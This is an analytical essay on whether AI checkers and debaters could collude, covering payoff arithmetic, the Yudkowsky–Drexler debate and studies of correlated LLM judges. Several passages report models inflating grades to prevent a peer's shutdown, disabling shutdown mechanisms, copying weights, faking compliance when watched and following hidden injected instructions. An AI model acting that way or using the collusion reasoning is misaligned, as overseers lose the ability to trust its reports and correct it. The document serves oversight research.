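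One known difficulty with debate is that an argument can have a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to make such arguments lose. One AI breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. If the evidence meets certain conditions and training reaches an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the first AI gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small margin of error.

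In cross-review, one AI criticises another's work without competing against it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites an experiment by Zachary Kenton and others in which a second model criticised the first before a language model awarded the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. The scheme assumes that the critic has nothing to gain from staying quiet.

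Several AIs can also audit each other. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score each AI's answer by how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict a second AI's answer. If the expert gives the second answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the first and 0.8 after, the first answer scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. This scoring doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost in malicious training, even though the expert had only 135 million. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the AIs and experts share prior beliefs and the others are honest, no AI gains by being the only one to deceive. The proof assumes that each AI answers from its own information, so it doesn't cover AIs that agree on their answers beforehand.

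Unlike the core, an equilibrium doesn't rule out two agents gaining by changing their behaviour together. Zero-sum debate prevents such joint gains only if the debaters care about nothing except their scores, which always add up to the same total. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but each debater also values at 5 some outcome they can bring about by misleading the judge. They can then gain a total of 10 by doing so.

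Making AIs debate as opponents can also be worse for learning than having them cooperate, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows. *The Alignment Waltz* instead trains two AIs together to give safe answers without refusing harmless requests. This may produce better answers, but both AIs would gain if the judge mistakenly raised their shared reward.

### When it pays to report a partner

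Suppose the theorem AI and the medicine AI audit each other's use of the data centre, and both have been taking machine time they aren't entitled to. Each can report the other or stay silent.

| | Medicine AI reports | Medicine AI stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem AI reports | 5 each | 10 to the theorem AI, 0 to the medicine AI |
| Theorem AI stays silent | 0 to the theorem AI, 10 to the medicine AI | 8 each |

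If two AIs set to check each other are separate agents and meet only once, each reports the other. An agent that reports gets 5 instead of 0 if the other reports too, and 10 instead of 8 if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the overseer wants the players to betray each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how competition authorities use the same idea against price-fixing. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined the group €2.93 billion.

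If the AIs have a binding agreement, they compare totals instead. The pair gets 16 if both stay silent and 10 if one or both report, so both stay silent. Raising the lone reporter's payment from 10 to 15 doesn't change this. The payment has to exceed 16, the pair's whole gain from silence, before they do better by having one member report and share the proceeds. If they can't share, they can toss a coin to decide who reports.

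Fining the partner who stays silent makes it harder to get a united pair to report. A fine of 6 gives separate agents another reason to report first, but it also reduces the pair's total, so the reward would now have to exceed 22. Larger groups are also harder to split. If ten AIs each gain 8 from silence, any one of them acting alone would still benefit from reporting for a payment of 10, but a united group would need more than 80 if a report left the other nine with nothing.

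Large rewards for reporting also give AIs a reason to misbehave. Suppose two AIs get 5 each if they never take extra machine time, but an AI that reports alone gets 18. The pair then gains by breaking the rules so that one can report the other. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

An overseer can avoid this by making silence less profitable. Suppose an outside audit catches a silent pair with probability q and leaves it with nothing. Silence is then worth 16(1 − q), which is less than the 10 from two honest reports when q is above 3/8. Warnings alone may not be enough. In experiments reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling AI agents in a market that they would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly.

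Two fairly patient AIs could protect each other without a binding agreement if they audit each other repeatedly. Suppose each stays silent until the other reports, and then reports in every later round. An AI that reports first gains 2 now but loses 3 in each later round. If its discount factor is δ, it does at least as well by staying silent when 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a contract that hides the reporter's identity from the other colluders, which should make retaliation harder. It bases the reward on the most that colluders could gain and requires a deposit to discourage false reports. Hiding the reporter works better in a large group, because if there are only two AIs, the one that didn't report knows that the other did. The proof that collusion is unstable also assumes that each agent chooses for itself.

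Scoring AIs by comparing their reports runs into the same difficulty. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two AIs each see a good or a bad sign. Half the time both signs are good, and otherwise exactly one is bad. People want the AIs to go ahead with some action only when both signs are good, but the AIs would always like to go ahead. The rewards cancel out that preference and add a score for the reports. Multiplied by nine to avoid fractions, the scores are:

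| Reports | Scores |
|---|---|
| Both good | 7 each |
| One good, one bad | 1 for reporting good, 9 for reporting bad |
| Both bad | −9 each |

An AI that sees a bad sign knows that the other saw a good one, so the truth earns it 9 and a lie earns it 7. An AI that sees a good sign expects 5 from the truth and 3 from a lie. Each therefore does better by being honest if the other is. But honest AIs average 6 each, while two that agree to report good signs whatever they see always get 7 each. They then go ahead every time, including the half of cases when they shouldn't. Larger scores would increase the gain from lying together in proportion.

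Changing the scores can't solve this if they depend only on the two reports, because a united pair would give whichever combination of reports scores highest, regardless of what it had seen. The overseer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the pair.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Drexler's reply

The arithmetic doesn't show whether AIs could reach such agreements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a group of sufficiently intelligent AIs "can probably behave as a single agent" even when people have set them against each other. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks nanotechnology designs by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, even without knowing what the checker wants.

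The argument has four premises:

- The AIs have something to gain by colluding.
- They can agree on how to divide it.
- Each can verify or predict that the other will keep to the deal.
- Humans can't join the deal themselves.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had already argued in a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that collusion is easy to prevent, and he restates the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his proposal, some AIs would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them, people would choose between the plans, and further AIs would carry them out and oversee the work. Drexler argues that collusion becomes fragile when there are many AIs with different histories and opposing roles, when they can share little information, and when each decision is made once by a system with no memory of earlier ones. He thinks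 it is especially fragile if a single defector can expose it.

Yudkowsky thinks almost any two AIs can gain by cooperating unless their utility functions are exact opposites. A commenter on a post by Drexler objected that two AIs that each want to remake the universe are in a zero-sum game, since only one can have it. Another replied that this ignores the humans who might switch both off. Suppose the universe is worth 1 to the AI that gets it and 0 to the other. If humans switch them off, both get 0. If they defeat the humans together and then toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5. The first commenter expected the stronger AI to turn on its partner eventually, but that wouldn't help people if the alliance had already defeated them.

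Yudkowsky doubts that zero-sum training would produce AIs with exactly opposed goals, because he thinks training an AI on an objective doesn't make it want that objective. If he is right, debaters with opposed scores could have other aims that are compatible.

Drexler questions whether the systems need to have such aims. He points out that language models learn to predict text and can simulate agents without being agents themselves. A checker that wants nothing beyond its task would have no reason to accept an offer of half the universe. This is a good reply for systems that only answer questions. It is weaker for AIs that carry out long tasks, because developers now train models for goal-directed behaviour, as Bergemann and colleagues note.

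Dividing the gain may be the easiest part of a deal between only two AIs. Hidden information can prevent efficient bargains, but crude offers often capture much of the gain, as the fixed price did in the sale of a server. An AI can openly offer half the gain to any checker, without haggling. With twenty AIs of different strengths, no division is as obvious, and some of them might do better in a smaller coalition.

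Drexler's case is strongest on verification. In the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that each AI could imagine a range of AIs it might be dealing with, and cooperate if enough of them would cooperate in return, so the AIs would not have to read each other's code. Drexler had already argued, in a note to the post, that an AI able to infer that others like itself exist would also infer that rivals and judges unlike itself exist, and would conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible.

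Adding more AIs protects better against collusion if they decide independently. Suppose collusion fails unless every AI joins, and each joins with a probability of 0.9. If they decide independently, two AIs collude 81 per cent of the time and twenty collude only 12 per cent of the time. But if they are all copies that reason in the same way, they collude 90 per cent of the time however many there are. The AI researcher Adam Jermyn raised this problem in the debate. He thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it.

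In replies collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler accepts that copies need careful treatment. He thinks designers should count several copies as one source of information for some purposes, and that many roles need systems that aren't copies. Idowu and colleagues cite some evidence that using different systems helps. In work by Keppo and others, adding agents and making their algorithms more diverse reduced collusion among language models.

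Another commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger one can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that large conspiracies are more likely to contain a defector. Which effect matters more depends on how many colluders the plot needs. A coup can succeed without everyone's support, but a single honest critic can expose a dangerous design if people are prepared to act on one objection. That policy causes false alarms. If twenty honest critics each wrongly object to 5 per cent of safe designs, and their errors are independent, 64 per cent of safe designs will draw at least one objection.

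Yudkowsky argues that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell whether it will keep its promises. He expects twenty superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. If people understood one well enough to trust it, he adds, they could make a deal with it directly and wouldn't need the other nineteen.

A critic replied that some of the twenty would probably share human values in part. These AIs might recognise each other and form a coalition with people. Because their faults would differ, a compromise among them could be better than what any one of them wanted. Another participant doubted that this would leave people in charge, since the AIs might still divide the universe among themselves, though in a way people would like slightly more.

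Under Drexler's proposal, people don't have to join the AIs' bargain. They decide which plans to use and can revise them as the work proceeds. But if the AIs can make a binding deal, the earlier arithmetic applies, and honest work has to be worth more to them than what they expect to gain from colluding. That might be feasible if the AIs think collusion would probably fail, but it is much harder if they think they would probably each win half the universe.

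### Who has to prove what

Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, so one failed arrangement does not refute him. He thinks that "dismissing promising approaches calls for something like a theorem". Jermyn found this standard unhelpful because researchers choosing which approaches to pursue need to know which are likely to work.

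Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either. He agreed that there could be a set of superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, but doubted that developers could find such a set with present training methods. He could believe that weaker AIs would fail to cooperate, but asked how those AIs could stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and so help people build strong defences first.

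Yudkowsky also saw a danger in the checking itself, because AIs that look for each other's deceptions have to think about minds, opponents and deceit, the subjects he would most like an AI not to think about. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds. The alarm would work only if people could see what the AI is thinking about, and in *AGI Ruin* he is pessimistic about that too.

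David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Drexler that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires large, carefully designed groups of AIs. In an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as AIs become superintelligent. The earlier examples support this distinction. Each debater has only one partner to predict, and no third AI can expose them. If they learned by self-play, they may also be copies of one model, in which case they lack the diversity that Drexler relies on to prevent collusion.

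Dalrymple also favours methods that limit what a deal could achieve. One is branch-and-bound, a search method that discards a group of options only after proving that none of them can beat the best option found so far. AIs can suggest where to search and how to prove that a group can be discarded. Colluding AIs could slow the search with bad suggestions, but they couldn't make its answer wrong. The method works only for problems that people can state precisely enough for a machine to check.

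### Gradual progress and competition

Yudkowsky's claim is about sufficiently intelligent agents, and current AIs can't merge. Some critics argue that AIs will gradually get better at coordinating, so people would see them beginning to act in larger blocs and could respond before the harm became extreme. On this view, people will hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do. Perfect coordination would come later, if at all, and until then AIs with different aims would have reason to keep to systems of law and trade, as people do.

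Even if progress is gradual, AIs can still end up acting as one agent. They also don't need to coordinate perfectly to exclude people. European powers often fought each other, yet they divided much of Africa between them at the expense of the people who lived there. A gradual change gives people time to respond only if they can detect it, and an overseer who relies on the AIs' own reports may hear nothing once the AIs start to collude.

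Dai argues that competition favours AIs that can merge, which would also make delay harder. He points out that if an AI's competitiveness depends largely on coordination, a safety method that keeps AIs competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate. An AI that lets people shut it down or correct it, for example, would have trouble merging with one that doesn't, or with one that takes corrections from different people. Developers who make their AIs bad at forming coalitions may therefore lose business to developers who don't.

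The measures Drexler recommends have a similar drawback. Idowu and colleagues note that restricting communication to prevent collusion also hinders legitimate cooperation. The pressure to merge should be weaker for checkers than for the AIs they check, because a checker doesn't need to merge to do its job and its owner wants it to be independent. But developing separate checkers costs money, so a company may prefer to use the same general-purpose model for both roles, even if it chose that model for working well with other AIs.

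## How independent are current AI checkers?

Two copies of one model tend to miss the same faults, even if they would never make a deal. Models from different companies may do so too, since they are trained on much of the same data. When several checkers approve bad work, they may have made the same mistake, all had goals that favored passing it, or agreed to let it pass. Most of the measurements are of shared mistakes rather than the agreements that Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligent checkers concerns.

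An overseer could plant faults in programs to tell whether a checker misses them through honest error, because of what it wants to happen to the AI it checks, or because the two have a deal. Suppose the theorem AI reviews 100 programs by the medicine AI, each with one planted fault. It misses 10 faults when it doesn't know who wrote the programs and nothing depends on its verdict, 25 when it learns that a bad result will get the medicine AI shut down, and 40 when the two can also exchange messages and will swap roles next week. The first 10 misses are probably honest errors. The next 15 come from what the theorem AI wants to happen to the medicine AI, and the last 15 suggest a deal. Experiments so far have mostly varied one of these conditions at a time.

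### What a panel of judges is worth

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published for surveys in 1965 converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n judges are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. This is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. If one judge's errors have a variance of σ², the average of n independent judges has a variance of σ²/n. With correlated errors the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because each judge's errors also move with those of the n − 1 others. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if it had only

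n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. Ten judges therefore count as 5.3 when ρ is 0.1 and as 1.8 when it is 0.5. The count can never exceed 1/ρ, so at 0.5 even a thousand judges count as fewer than two.

The formula describes how precise the average verdict is, not how often every checker misses the same fault. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, a fault gets past all three 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. All three miss the 5 per cent of faults in that blind spot, and they almost never all miss any other fault. About 5 per cent of faults therefore get through, fifty times as many as before. The errors in this example have a correlation of about 0.47, so the formula treats a hundred such checkers as equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. But the hundred would still let through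 about 5 per cent of faults, while two independent checkers would let through 1 per cent.

### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But one Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

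Kim and colleagues then had some models judge others, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it had given the same answer. The overrating was largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

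*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in the judges it studied. Its measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If two models agree on a fraction c of questions, and independent models of the same accuracy would agree on a fraction c₀, their similarity is (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀). For example, two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so if they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

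In the experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the free answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

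Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models even when they compared only models from different developers. They caution that their results are correlations. Proving that similarity causes the bias in judging would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with an expected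 0.02 per cent. By voting, the panel got 72.0 per cent of the pairs right, while its best member alone got 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent by voting.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent judges even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Difficult questions could also lead otherwise unrelated judges to err on the same pairs. When Kohli sorted the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall.

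Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models closer to the current best. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* used a much larger panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to label products for online shops.

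| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

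A panel can be useful even if it counts as few independent judges. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) still did better than any of its members. The three frontier judges counted as only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a majority of the five small models. Better judges miss fewer faults, but a second good judge is likely to miss the same ones, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks.

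### Favouring and protecting other models

A judge might also favour a model for reasons other than a shared mistake. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions without seeing who had written them. On average, they ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Seven of the eight also favoured their own answers when they had no scoring criteria. Since the judges saw no names, the most likely cause is that the judge and the writer prefer similar answers, though a model might recognise its own style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work that links such preferences to how familiar or predictable the judge finds a text.

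Two other studies found no such bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to control for quality, subtracted the preferences that the other judges shared, and found no favouritism in any of three model families. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.59 for Claude's and 0.60 for Gemini's. Family favouritism therefore seems to vary with the task and the judges. A study needs an independent measure of quality to detect it, because a judge may rate one family's answers higher when they are in fact better.

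There is stronger evidence that models protect other AIs when something is at stake. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models on office tasks that affected another AI. In one task, the model graded the other AI's answers, which deserved a low score, knowing that a low score would lead to that AI's shutdown. Some models inflated the score. In other tasks, models switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the other AI's weights to a safe server. All eight models did some of these things, in up to 99 per cent of trials, and did them more often for AIs that had cooperated with them before. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other AI. The models learned of their past dealings with it from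 documents they found during the task.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the models. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not always its size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication team also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This counts against loyalty among AIs as the explanation, but a checker that is lenient toward anyone it might harm will still approve bad work.

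There was also no bargain, because the AI under review offered nothing and didn't ask for help. The models' reasoning suggests that they weren't simply confused. In 99 per cent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. So the checker and the AI it checked had compatible aims without negotiating, and a reward for defecting wouldn't have separated them because they had no deal to defect from.

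### Coordination without a deal

Agents that share an aim can still fail to act together, as the two lifeboat crews did. In Riedl's guessing game, 200 groups played under each of three prompts. Only one prompt produced stable, complementary roles, but success did not differ significantly between prompts. Neither alignment on the target nor a division of roles predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, and each strengthened the benefit of the other by 27 per cent. Groups of a small Llama model mostly failed to settle into roles, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others would do.

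These results bear on integration as a test of unity, but they don't show what the agents would do if they chose their own target, because the target was set in their instructions. The method would also be hard for an overseer to apply to a single group. Riedl found overwhelming evidence of joint structure after pooling the groups, but only about 3.5 per cent of them passed the usual significance threshold on the measure based on the group's error.

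### Making and keeping deals

Current AI agents reach agreements easily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over supply contracts by exchanging numerical offers. The agents agreed 96.4 per cent of the time, and the most advanced models captured 98.3 per cent of the possible gains. Such models would have little trouble dividing the proceeds of a simple collusive deal.

Current AI models negotiate worse when the terms are complicated or the future is uncertain. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in negotiations over eleven-week catering contracts. The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the deals failed to benefit both sides. Among the environments the paper analyses in detail, the one with the most unpredictable supplies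 had only three of nine pairings produce contracts that benefited both parties. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found a similar tendency to settle in talks among several parties. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement 99.5 per cent of the time, and the rate of agreements worse than an outside option was 67.8 per cent. With reasoning, these rates were 95.5 and 14.7 per cent.

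Keeping the deal was the larger problem. Sajja and colleagues next had each model carry out contracts with a computer-controlled partner that honoured them as long as the model did. The models had instructions to maximise their own gains, and broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help, but the rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent when the prompt forbade unprovoked breaches or told the models they would deal with the same partner again.

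If AIs treated a collusive deal in the same way, a checker that approved bad work in return for a later favour would often not receive the favour. This supports Drexler's view that collusion is fragile, but only weakly, because these models were pursuing short-term profit under instructions, and a model that valued the collusive outcome for its own sake might be more reliable. Some agents have already coordinated without permission. *Peer preservation in LLMs* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents formed a group through a message board they had built, took unauthorised actions to help one another, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

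An AI may be able to get a checker's approval without offering anything in return. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested agents that bargain on a user's behalf. When the other party's messages contained hidden instructions, the agents followed them in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A designer AI could similarly hide an instruction to approve in its own work, and an overseer who found the bad approval might mistake it for a deal between the two AIs.

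### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each kind of experiment can detect some causes of joint failure and not others.

| Evidence | Shared error | Shared aims | Bargained agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Goel, Kohli, Hossain and their colleagues | Measures it directly | Can't detect it, since nothing is at stake | Can't detect it |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Detects a shared taste, which may be an error | Can't separate it from taste | Can't detect it |
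| Potter and colleagues | Holds the task fixed, so error can't explain the differences between partners | Detects it | Can't detect it, since the other AI offers nothing |
| Riedl | Can't detect it | Supplies the aim in the instructions | Rules it out, since the agents can't communicate |
| Sajja and colleagues | Can't detect it | Gives the parties separate aims | Measures whether agents make deals and keep them |

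The remedy for shared error is evidence that is wrong on different items. Changing the prompt's wording barely affected Kohli's count, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9. Choosing only the best judge from each developer also lowered it to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall. By contrast, panels of ten human labels from the same data had counts of 4.0 to 5.8. Running a program or checking a proof can provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

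Mixing strong and weak models can also help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But the three best frontier models alone reached 93.3 per cent, so independence is worth having only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing the choice on about 100 cases with trusted answers.

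Those cases need to resemble the work the panel will judge. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges with the same weakness failed together. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the formula's count rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel had become less reliable. An overseer who watched only the correlation would have thought the panel was improving.

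Using checkers from more developers does little about shared aims, since all eight models in Potter and colleagues' study protected other AIs. It makes more sense to hide from the checker who did the work and what will happen if it fails, and to let someone else decide the consequences. The overseer can then plant faults in the work to test whether the checker's verdicts change when it is told the stakes. The checker must not notice the test, because some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they didn't.

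Training may only change the form the protection takes. The replication tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. The combined rate of misbehaviour stayed at about 15 to 18 per cent. Between the first and last stages, the rate of copying another AI's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, which would have looked like a success if nothing else had been measured, but the rate of pretending to comply under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent.

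Bargains between checkers call for the measures that Drexler and the competition authorities recommend, such as limits on private messages and rewards for reporting that are larger than the whole group's gain from staying silent. Sajja and colleagues found that models kept their contracts better when they expected to meet again, which is another reason to change the pairings often. New pairings should also make checkers less likely to protect familiar partners. Developers may need these measures more if they train AIs to keep their promises, as customers will want, because the AIs could then keep promises to each other as reliably as promises to customers. But two checkers that have never met can still have the same blind spot, so preventing every deal would leave the 5 per cent of faults that both would miss anyway.
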